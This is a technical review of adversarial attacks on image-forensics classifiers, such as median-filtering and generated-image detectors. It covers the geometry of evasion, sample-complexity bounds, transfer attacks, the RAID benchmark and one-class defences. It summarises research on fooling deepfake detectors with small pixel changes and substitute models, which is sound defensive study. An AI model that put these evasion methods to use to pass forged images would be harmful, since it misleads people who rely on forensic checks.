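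A good rule for extending labels beyond the examples can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, with a method that guarantees correct labels only inside a ball around each example. If the two classes lie on parallel flat sheets a distance 2 apart, and the attacker can move a point by $\epsilon = 0.5$ towards the other sheet, the nearest-neighbour rule needs an example within 1.41 of every point on the sheets, while the ball method needs one within 0.87. The difference in the number of examples is small when the sheets are one-dimensional, but with $k = 20$ the ball method needs about 18,000 times as many. Neither method's requirement depends on $d$.

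They tested this with two-dimensional sheets. Nearest neighbours withstood every attack after training on 450 examples, but some attacks still fooled a neural network trained on 6,498 examples with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the designer attacks the training examples and teaches the network the correct labels for the altered examples.

The same geometry is a reason to enclose the pristine class. If the two manifolds are at least $g$ apart and the detector accepts only points within $\rho$ of a pristine example, a manipulated image must change by at least $g - \rho$ to be accepted, whatever the number of dimensions. The detector needs no examples from the tube, but it does need a pristine example within $\rho$ of every genuine photograph to avoid false alarms, and the number of pristine examples required still grows exponentially with $k$.

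All of this assumes a gap between the classes and a small $k$, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take the low dimension of real data as given. Median filtering may leave little gap between the pristine and manipulated manifolds, because it barely changes a photograph that is already very smooth.

### The extra samples that robustness needs

A statistical analysis gives a much smaller number. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. Their means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1. Each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The noise in any one coordinate can be far larger than the signal, but because there are many coordinates, a single training example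 is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% error.

Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reduce the error under attack to 1%. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning method gets about half the attacked inputs wrong, averaged over the possible values of $\theta$.

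A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Averaging $n$ training examples, with the sign of one class reversed, gives a weight vector $w$. Each of its coordinates is the true signal plus leftover noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On an ordinary input, the signals add up to a score of about $d$, and the leftover noise mostly cancels. An attacker can use the sign of each weight to choose changes that all move the score in the same direction. The score then shifts by roughly $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is less than $d$ only if $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the number of examples needed is too.

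The square root of 686 is about 26, and the square root of 825,440, the number of pixels in a 1072×770 image, is about 909. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these are not estimates for a real detector, but they are far smaller than $10^{206}$. They are smaller because the Gaussian model lets the learner assume that a flat boundary is correct everywhere, so it only has to find the boundary's direction, whereas the covering count assumes nothing about how labels vary between examples.

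The lower bound holds for any procedure that turns samples into a two-way decision, including one that encloses a single class. Schmidt and colleagues let the attacker alter inputs of both classes, while a forger alters only manipulated images, but their proof still works for the forger if the allowed change is twice as large. Given the training sample, the best available description of each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the two clouds differ only in their centres. If the forger can move the manipulated centre onto the pristine one, the sample gives no way to tell the resulting images from pristine ones. These images lie where pristine photographs are expected, rather than in an unexplored region.

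The gap also depends on the kind of data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, stresses this dependence and calls the extra requirement the "sample complexity gap". In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, although linear classifiers without the rounding step still need many more. In their experiments, rounding helped on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but made no noticeable difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. It would be a poor defence for a forensic detector, because the traces of median filtering are differences of only a few brightness levels, which rounding would also erase.

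Schmidt and colleagues also found this lack of generalisation in practice. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to classify its whole training set correctly under attack, but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images.

### Errors within the data distribution

Attacked inputs can be valid members of their class, although the empty-region account seems to imply that they look unlike anything in either class. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point comes from. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by gradient steps, returning the point to its own sphere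 after each step so that it stayed in its class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that some such closeness is unavoidable on this data set. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

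$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 99% accuracy and $n = 500$, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To raise it to 0.23, the classifier must reduce its error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, for any choice of pole. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. But a cap that contains 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, where most of the other points are. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) derives similar bounds for a wider range of distributions.

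This theorem holds for any model, including one that encloses a class. Enclosing the pristine class would therefore help on such data only if it lowered the error rate on unattacked inputs. More data should also help by lowering that rate, and in one case it did. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It learned to separate the spheres perfectly when trained on the full 50 million examples. When trained on one million, it also made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid was wrong along more than half of its 500 axes, and an attacker could find inputs it misclassified.

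Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres are under-sampled. The spheres have 499 dimensions, and 50 million training points is fewer than $2^{26}$. By the Gaussian approximation behind the theorem, a random point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 away from the nearest of the roughly 25 million training points there. The errors are thus normal inputs, on the data distribution, that lie far from every training example.

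However, the points that the network labels correctly are just as far from the training data, so distance from the examples cannot explain why the network gets one point right and another, 0.18 away, wrong. The form of the classifier matters more here. As Schmidt and colleagues remark, the two classes differ only in their distance from the centre, and a detector that measured this distance would need hardly any data. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which worked so well on the flat sheets, do badly on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to inner points than to other outer ones. With radii of 1 and 1.3, the typical distance is 1.64 to inner points and 1.84 to other outer points.

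It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs. When Gilmer and colleagues tried to extend the bound to MNIST, they could construct a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors much closer, at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not force a digit classifier to be as fragile as this network, and there is no obvious reason to think that it forces image detectors to be that fragile either.

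### Attacks that leave the manifold

Both kinds of error can occur in the same classifier. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, separated them with a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. An ordinary attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stutz and colleagues then looked for the valid letter image closest to each attacked image, keeping the typeface and letter fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly straight off the manifold.

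They also attacked by changing the program's parameters, so the result was always another valid letter, slightly more slanted or rotated. Such attacks exist, but they were much harder to find and usually changed the pixels more.

Stutz and colleagues regard errors on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors, and these became rarer as they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images. The success rate of attacks that were not restricted to the manifold barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. They found the same pattern with handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, for which they had to approximate the manifold. This fits the covering argument well, since extra examples on the manifold don't cover the space around it.

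The direction of the attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any change leads nearly straight off a manifold that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the letters' manifold had ten dimensions, a random change to the 784 pixels would have only about 11% of its length along the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angles of attacks for data on two circles. In a plane, 88% of attacks pointed within 10° of straight off the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% of attacks did, but so would over 99% of random directions. Only the result in the plane suggests that attacks point off the manifold more than random changes do.

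Random directions do not fool a detector as easily as chosen ones do, as Barni and colleagues found with their resizing detector. Random noise also moves inputs off any low-dimensional manifold, so being off the manifold is not enough for evasion. The attacker has to find directions in which the detector mislabels inputs.

An enclosing classifier should detect images that leave the manifold, but only if its boundary is closer to the manifold than the attack moves the image. In the letter experiment, the distance from the manifold was essentially the size of the attack. The attack on the median-filtering detector had an MSE of 0.22, a typical change of about half a brightness level. Ordinary camera sensor noise may well be larger, so an enclosure in pixel space that accepted all genuine photographs could easily accept the attacked ones too. An enclosure in feature space could do better if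 the features respond more strongly to the attack than to camera noise.

These experiments used very small images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that earlier work on off-manifold attacks was similarly limited, relying on synthetic data and small datasets. Of the papers it lists, the one by Tanay and Griffin comes closest to the empty-region account. They conjectured that the class boundary extends beyond the region where the data lie and can run close to that region.

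### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the idea that evasion depends on badly placed boundaries at all. In their view the classifier has learned patterns that really do distinguish the classes, but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. They write a feature as a function $\phi(x)$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and call it useful if it correlates with the label $y = \pm 1$:

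$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\phi(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

A useful feature is robust if some correlation remains after the attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and takes no account of robustness.

Suppose, following their Gaussian model, that a detector uses two independent measurements. The sturdy one averages +1 for pristine images and −1 for manipulated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fragile one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The fragile measurement is far more accurate, since on its own it would be wrong about three times in ten million, while the sturdy one would be wrong about once in 44. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 for the sturdy one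 and 250 for the fragile one. An average manipulated image therefore scores $-4 - 25 = -29$. An attacker can bring this score to zero with a total change of 0.116, almost all of it in the fragile measurement. If the detector used only the sturdy measurement, the attacker would have to change it by 1.

More data cannot help here. A designer with unlimited examples would still arrive at weights of 4 and 250, because they are correct for unattacked images.

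Enclosing the pristine class makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on the sturdy measurement. Suppose the detector accepts only images within three standard deviations of the pristine average, taking both measurements together. The attacker must then change the sturdy measurement too, which raises the total change needed from 0.116 to about 0.54. If the detector had only the fragile measurement, the change needed would rise only from 0.10 to 0.14. Image forensics may be close to this second case, since there may be no sturdy feature that separates filtered photographs from unfiltered ones. If so, one-class classifiers would lack much of the "intrinsic security" that Barni and colleagues attribute to them.

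This account and the empty-region account can both describe the attack in the example. If the attacker moves the fragile measurement all the way to its pristine average of 0.1, that value is typical of pristine images, while the sturdy measurement's value of −1 is typical of manipulated ones. Almost no training images of either class would have both values.

#### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested their view with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule, and they labeled the altered image with that class. To a person, nearly every altered image looks unchanged and has the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new network on only the altered images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. Its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for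 guessing among the ten classes. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 64.4%.

The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. If the attack had only moved images into regions that one network labelled arbitrarily, a new network trained on those images could not have learned to recognise real photographs.

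They also did the reverse, producing a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network relies on, and then training a network on it in the ordinary way. Under attacks with an L2 distance of 0.5, this network classified 21.9% of test images correctly, compared with 0% for a network trained on the original images. Its accuracy without attacks fell from 95.3% to 85.4%. The number of training images was unchanged, so the gain in robustness came from changing their content.

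Ilyas and colleagues consider their view consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. A network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image, so it should need more images. Their view also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

#### Features and bugs

The mislabelling experiment does not rule out other causes. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that do not exploit useful features, and a network trained on those attacked images learns nothing that carries over to normal ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes their interpretation.

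*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) allows for both causes. It separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of trained weights. Evasion through an arbitrarily labelled empty region would be such a bug. A detector retrained from a different random start or with a different architecture may label that region differently and so catch the attack, but it will probably relearn a fragile feature that distinguishes the classes.

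One could therefore attack one image detector and submit the resulting images to others. If the attacks fail on the others, that points to bugs, but if they succeed and all the detectors were trained on the same photographs, the cause remains uncertain. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a single shift defeats every classifier trained on the same small sample because there is too little data. Training a second detector on a separate and much larger collection would help to distinguish a shortage of data from a fragile feature.

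## Laboratory attacks on two-class image detectors

Two detectors trained on similar photographs may label the same empty region of feature space differently, so an attack that relies on that region may work on one detector and fail on the other. An attacker who cannot inspect the real detector therefore has reason to avoid such regions, even though the defender is weakest there. Biggio and colleagues accounted for this in the design of their 2013 attack.

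### The search for an evading input

Gradient ascent raises the score in small steps. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, like the median-filtering detector, the direction of each step is

$$\nabla f(x) = 2\gamma \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x)\,(x_i - x).$$

Each pristine support vector pulls the sample towards itself and each manipulated one pushes it away, but distant vectors have little effect. A manipulated image often starts close to other manipulated images, so the first steps may move it away from them without bringing it near any pristine example.

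Whether this is enough depends on how the classifier labels empty space. In the earlier four-point example with three pristine points, empty space scored 0.5, so moving away from the manipulated point in any direction led to evasion. With one pristine point and three manipulated ones, empty space scores −0.5. The attacker's score then climbs from −1 to about −0.5 and stays there. At a distance of 5 from the pristine point, the slope towards it is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is too small in practice to guide the search.

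Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that the attacker maximises. With positive scores for pristine inputs, their objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \hat f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{pristine}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the score of the real detector, or of a substitute if the attacker cannot see the real one. The sum over the $n$ pristine examples the attacker has collected estimates how densely pristine data fill the space around $x$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far each example's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Suppose the stranded attacker in the four-point example adds such a term with $\lambda = 1$ and the kernel $e^{-s^2/10}$, where $s$ is the distance to the pristine point. The slope at a distance of 5 is then 0.08 instead of $2 \times 10^{-10}$,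 so the search can reach the pristine point.

The term is included mainly because the attacker is uncertain about empty regions of feature space. The score alone does not reveal these regions, because it estimates which class is more likely for a given input, not how common such inputs are. A substitute and the real detector are more likely to classify an input the same way if it lies among known pristine examples. However, staying among these examples makes the attacker's route less direct, which usually means changing the input more.

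### The PDF experiments

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since deleting an object can corrupt the file. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, trained the detectors on half of them, and set the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files raised a false alarm.

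An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. Evading an RBF-kernel SVM took somewhat more. Without the density term, attacks using substitute classifiers trained on only 100 files labeled by the real detector worked nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge.

The neural network seemed far more secure at first because its score was almost flat away from the boundary, so for many files the search never got started. Adding the density term let many more files evade the neural network and some of the RBF-kernel SVMs, even when the attacker knew the detector completely. The term therefore helps the search as well as compensating for the attacker's uncertainty about the detector. It made the attack less successful against the linear SVM, because the shortest way across a linear boundary does not necessarily lead towards legitimate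 files.

These detectors were small by today's standards, and an attacker can change a PDF file in different ways from a photograph. A failed attack on a modern image detector may likewise mean only that the search was poor.

### Detectors built on hand-made features

With SPAM features, the attacker must also find pixels that produce the desired vector. Marra, Poggi and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 that requires knowledge of the features but not of the classifier. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes how this method makes local changes to the manipulated image until its features come close to those of the pristine image, within a limit on distortion. The attack is effective but slow, because the attacker must recalculate the features after every change. An attacker who also knows the classifier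 can instead aim for the nearest point across the boundary. This is quicker, but the resulting image is less likely to evade other detectors.

An attack published by Chen, Tondi and colleagues in 2017 takes the second route and works directly on whole-number pixel values. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) tested it against SVMs that used the same 686 SPAM features as the detector in the running example. The SVMs were trained on 1,400 photographs and their manipulated copies, and tested on 600 more. They made no errors on unattacked test images, but when the attacker had perfect knowledge of them, they missed every manipulated image. This was true for three sizes of median filter and for adaptive histogram equalization, a form of contrast enhancement.

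For the 3×3 median filter, attacks that stopped at the boundary caused an average distortion equivalent to an MSE of about 0.14. Continuing until the detector's estimated probability of manipulation fell to 10% raised the MSE to about 0.25. A considerable safety margin therefore added little distortion, but achieving it was slow, taking around two hours per image on an ordinary four-core computer.

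Only 59 of the 2,800 training images were support vectors, meaning they had non-zero weights, in the 3×3 median-filtering detector. In the four-point example, the kernel was so narrow that every training point became a support vector. The real detector has a smoother boundary determined by a few images, so its empty regions may not behave like those in the example.

### Neural detectors of edited photographs

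Attacking a neural network is usually easier, because the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the score. Gragnaniello and colleagues compared an SVM on SPAM-like features with three networks: a small one by Bayar and Stamm, one by Cozzolino and colleagues that reproduces SPAM-like features, and the 42-layer Xception. They trained the detectors on 128×128-pixel patches from six cameras and phones and tested them on patches from three others. The manipulations were blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering and resizing, each in an easy and a difficult version.

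One very simple attack moves every pixel one brightness level up or down in a single step, for an MSE of 1. When computed with full knowledge of the Bayar and Stamm network, it reduced that network's detection rate to zero for seven of the eight manipulations and to 0.02% for the eighth. The other two networks were sometimes less fragile. Cozzolino's network, for example, still detected 88% of patches processed with a 7×7 median filter, which strongly alters fine structure.

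The next table gives the percentage of 3×3 median-filtered patches that each detector caught. Each row after the first gives the results for an attack computed on one network and then tested on all four detectors.

| Attack computed on | SPAM-like features and SVM | Bayar and Stamm | Cozzolino | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayar and Stamm | 87 | 0 | 45 | 10 |
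| Cozzolino | 92 | 100 | 6 | 35 |
| Xception | 100 | 44 | 100 | 8 |

Every network missed most of the patches attacked with its own gradients. The SVM, which nobody attacked directly in this experiment, still caught at least 87% of them.

### Detectors of generated images

Other detectors are designed to distinguish photographs from generated images. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, mainly attacked a network that Wang and colleagues had trained on 720,000 images, half real and half generated by ProGAN. This detector had attracted attention because it also recognised images from ten other generators. Its AUC was 0.97 on a large mixed collection.

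With full access to the detector and its threshold set for 5% false alarms, Carlini and Farid got half of the generated images labelled real by changing 1% of the pixels by one brightness level. This is an MSE of about 0.01, far less than was needed to evade the median-filtering detectors. Changing just under 11% of the pixels worked for nearly all images. Even smaller changes worked in theory, but rounding to whole pixel values erased them.

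The opposite attack, making real photographs look generated, had to change almost 7% of the pixels to succeed half the time. By this measure, generated images lay closer to the boundary than real ones. One possible reason is that the detector labels an image real whenever it detects no traces of a generator. The region it labels real would then include many images that look nothing like ordinary photographs.

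Two other attacks did not need a separate calculation for each image. Adding the same visible patch of noise, covering 1% of each image, lowered the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. The researchers also found one setting of the low-level attributes of the generator StyleGAN that made its faces pass as real to the detector. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and the faces were just as realistic as before.

An attacker does not need access to the detector. Carlini and Farid trained a smaller network on ProGAN images and altered fakes to fool that network, again changing no pixel value by more than one level. This substitute had an AUC of only 0.85, but the altered fakes lowered the AUC of Wang's detector from 0.96 to 0.22. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated altered fakes as more likely to be real than it rated real photographs.

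#### The RAID benchmark

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) turned attacks of this kind into a standard test set in *RAID*. They attacked seven detectors of generated images, using four image generators and letting each pixel value change by up to 8, 16 or 32 levels out of 255. Some of the published detectors did badly on the new images even without an attack. Wang's had an AUC of 0.46, so the researchers retrained it and three others on suitable data before attacking them, which raised the AUC of Wang's detector to 0.99.

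At a limit of 16 levels, attacks with full knowledge of the detector reduced every detector's AUC to 0.05 or less, and in five cases to 0.00. After retraining, Wang's detector performed almost perfectly on unattacked images, but the retraining did not protect it against these attacks.

To build the benchmark, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors at once, then tested the images on five recent detectors from independent groups. All five performed worse. At 16 levels, OmniAID's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34. The AUCs of the other three fell less, to between 0.56 and 0.67.

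The paper's "attack success rate" is the relative fall in AUC, not the share of images that evade detection. The attack also altered the real photographs to make them look generated, whereas a forger would change only the fakes and presumably lower the AUC less. The changes are also large. A limit of 16 levels allows an MSE of up to 256, and the attacked images averaged 0.63 on SSIM, a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that the changes are invisible.

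#### Work from 2026

Some detectors of generated images don't use a classifier trained on two classes. They pass the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and measure how much the copy differs from the original. This error tends to be smaller for generated images than for photographs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes attacks that evaded three such detectors by imperceptibly changing generated images to increase the error. The attacks also transferred between the detectors. Like many two-class classifiers, these detectors have a very large acceptance region, because they label an image real whenever the autoencoder copies it badly, for whatever reason.

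Recent papers also describe new kinds of attack. *TIGA* (2026) steers an image past detectors while a generator is still producing it, instead of altering the finished picture. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) tests what someone without technical resources could do with image-processing methods described on the public web. A language model proposes settings for each image without querying the detector. Most of these methods had little effect on the six detectors tested. Defenders have also begun to plan for stronger opponents. The threat model in *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a new detector, includes attacks computed on several substitute models.

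### When attacks transfer

Forensics researchers at first had reason to think that attackers with limited knowledge of a detector would struggle to evade it. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks on one network also worked on another with different training photographs, a different architecture, or both. They concluded that the attacks were "generally non-transferable". *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) later said that they had "proved" this, which is an overstatement, since Barni, Kallas and colleagues themselves wanted the result tested further.

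In their experiments, a stronger attack was much more likely to fool a second network. They computed an attack on one median-filtering detector and tried it on a network with a different architecture. It succeeded 18% of the time with an MSE of about 0.07 and 82% of the time with an MSE of about 6.5, although the stronger version left visible traces in smooth areas. When the second network was also trained on different photographs, the success rates were 0.8% and 80%. The attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the first network, so the weaker version left images barely across that network's boundary. A second network with a slightly different boundary could easily detect them.

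An attack's success did not depend only on its strength. Against detectors of resizing, the stronger attack succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on the network with the different architecture. Success could also depend on the direction of transfer. One strong attack worked 69% of the time when transferred from a network trained on camera photographs to one trained on phone photographs, but the same kind of attack worked 0.2% of the time in the other direction.

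Gragnaniello and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Attacks on resizing detectors often transferred very well, while those on median-filtering detectors often did not. The tasks differed somewhat, as one group studied images reduced to 80% of their size, the other studied enlarged images, and the filters differed in size. Still, the two studies together give no basis for considering detectors of one manipulation safe from transferred attacks and detectors of another unsafe.

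Three of the seven detectors in RAID build on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Attacks computed on any one of these three lowered the AUC of the other two by at least 78%, but hardly affected the convolutional detectors of Wang and of Corvi and colleagues. Those two were highly vulnerable to attacks computed on each other. Every attack computed on a single detector left at least one of the other six almost unaffected.

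Attacking several detectors at once removed most of this protection. Eddoubi and colleagues left out one detector at a time, attacked the other six together, and tested the resulting images on the one left out. At 16 levels, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. The attacker no longer had to guess which family the left-out detector belonged to.

The early and recent results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The 2018 tests mostly used tiny changes computed on one network, whereas RAID uses changes that can be thousands of times larger in MSE, computed on a varied group of networks. The experiment by Carlini and Farid fits this explanation less well, because one-level changes computed on one substitute were enough. However, their substitute and its target were networks of the same general design, trained on images from the same generator.

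### Hiding a random choice of features

A defender can try to make the real detector differ from the attacker's substitute. Chen and colleagues proposed picking $k$ of the 686 SPAM features at random, training the SVM on those alone, and keeping the choice secret. They assume the attacker knows everything else, including the training data, but cannot send images to the real detector to see how it responds. The attacker instead attacks a detector that uses all 686 features.

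They first analysed a simplified model in which pristine and manipulated feature vectors follow Gaussian distributions with means $u$ and $-u$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best detector computes $f(v) = (\Sigma^{-1}u)^{\mathsf T} v$. Without an attack, its error rate is $\Phi(-z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $z = \sqrt{u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}u}$.

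Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the attack, so that $\alpha = 1$ takes a manipulated vector exactly to the boundary of the full detector and $\alpha = 2$ takes it equally far beyond. If the features are independent with equal variance, the detector with the hidden subset misses an attacked image with probability $\Phi(-z_{\text{att}})$, where

$$z_{\text{att}} = -\,\frac{(\alpha - 1)\,z\,\sqrt{\eta}}{\sqrt{1 + \eta\,\alpha\,(\alpha - 2)}}$$

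and $\eta$ is the fraction of $\lVert u \rVert^2$ that the chosen features retain. Take 300 equally informative features, a hidden subset of 30, and $z = 4$, which gives $\eta = 0.1$. Without attacks, hiding the features raises the error rate from about 0.003% to 10%. The attack succeeds 50% of the time for $\alpha = 1$, 60% for $\alpha = 1.2$ and 90% for $\alpha = 2$.

At $\alpha = 2$, the attack makes the distribution of manipulated vectors identical to that of pristine ones. No choice of features can then separate the two, and the detector accepts attacked images as often as pristine ones. Using a secret subset of features protects only against attacks that leave some difference between the distributions.

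Real features depend on one another, which helps the defender considerably. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, with means of 1 and 0.5 for pristine images and −1 and −0.5 for manipulated ones. The best detector gives the first feature a weight of 2.9 and the second a weight of −2.1, because the second mainly corrects for variation that the two share. An attack on this detector moves an average manipulated vector from (−1, −0.5) to about (−0.58, −0.80), on the boundary. A detector using either feature alone still labels the result manipulated, and the attack has moved the second feature further from that feature's own decision threshold.

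The experiments with SVMs partly support this. With 20 features out of 686, the detector missed no unattacked median-filtered images and raised almost no false alarms. The attack on pixels, which always fooled the full detector, succeeded 29% to 59% of the time, depending on the safety margin. For histogram equalization, the range was 36% to 55%. Chen and colleagues summarise this as a fall from nearly 100% to less than 40%, but that describes only the lower end of both ranges.

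They also tested an attacker who expects the defence and attacks the average of 50 or 100 detectors, each with its own random subset. With features instead of pixels, this worked about as well as attacking the full detector, but less well for median filtering.

A success rate of 29% to 59% may deter a forger who has one chance to pass one particular image, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who can use any suitable picture. Carlini and Farid point out that a detector that catches 90% of generated portraits lets one through after ten uploads on average. By the same arithmetic, two to four attacked images would be enough on average, if their chances were independent. Repeated uploads would also give the attacker feedback that was unavailable in the experiment.

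### Where the attacked images end up

Neither the success rate nor the distortion of an attack shows whether the image reached an unexplored region or one full of pristine examples.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until a linear SVM classified it as a "7". The altered image looked only faintly like a 7 when the attack omitted the density term, and like a mixture of the two digits when the attack included it. This is consistent with the idea that a two-class detector can accept inputs unlike either class, although the SVM was trained on only 100 examples.

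In the median-filtering tests on photographs, each of the four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 8% of genuine patches. If the attack had restored the statistics of a pristine photograph, the attacked patches should have passed all four, but the SVM caught practically all the patches that fooled Xception. Gragnaniello and colleagues conclude that, at least for median filtering, the added noise exploits weaknesses of the detector and does not restore pristine features.

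They also tested an attack in which a generator network learns to undo the filtering. After they improved an existing version of this attack, every detector caught fewer than half of the treated patches. The treated images may be closer to pristine ones, or they may exploit a weakness that all the detectors share.

Even an attack that clearly does not restore the photograph may exploit a feature the detector has learned, rather than an empty region with an arbitrary label. Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled Wang's detector and found a regular pattern aligned with the 8×8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that a compression artefact in the training data helped to separate real from generated images. If so, the detector had learned a predictive but fragile feature of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe, which would also explain why the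 attack transferred so well.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested random noise, within the same limits as their attack on held-out detectors. The noise lowered the AUC by 10% to 16%, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%. Heavy noise probably also moves an image away from the training data, so it should have lowered the AUC more if these detectors labelled all unfamiliar images real. Several detectors evidently share some of the directions that fool them. Empty regions could still be involved, but their labels would have to come from something the detectors share, such as their design or training data.

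A more direct test would be to measure the distance, in the detector's own feature space, from each attacked image to the nearest pristine and manipulated training examples, and compare these distances with those for new, unaltered photographs. If attacked images were no farther from pristine examples than new photographs are, the empty-region account would be wrong for that detector. If they were unusually far from both classes, the account would gain support, and an attacker should have to make larger changes to evade a detector that rejects such distant points.

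## Experiments with classifiers that enclose the pristine class

A one-class classifier trains on pristine images alone and learns a boundary around the region of feature space they occupy. It labels everything outside that boundary as manipulated, even an image that resembles no manipulation its designer has seen. An attacker therefore can't use empty regions of feature space to evade it, and should have to change an image more to get it accepted.

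### One-class classifiers

Barni and colleagues used a one-class SVM, in a form due to Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues. Its score is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K(x_i, x) - \rho, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1,$$

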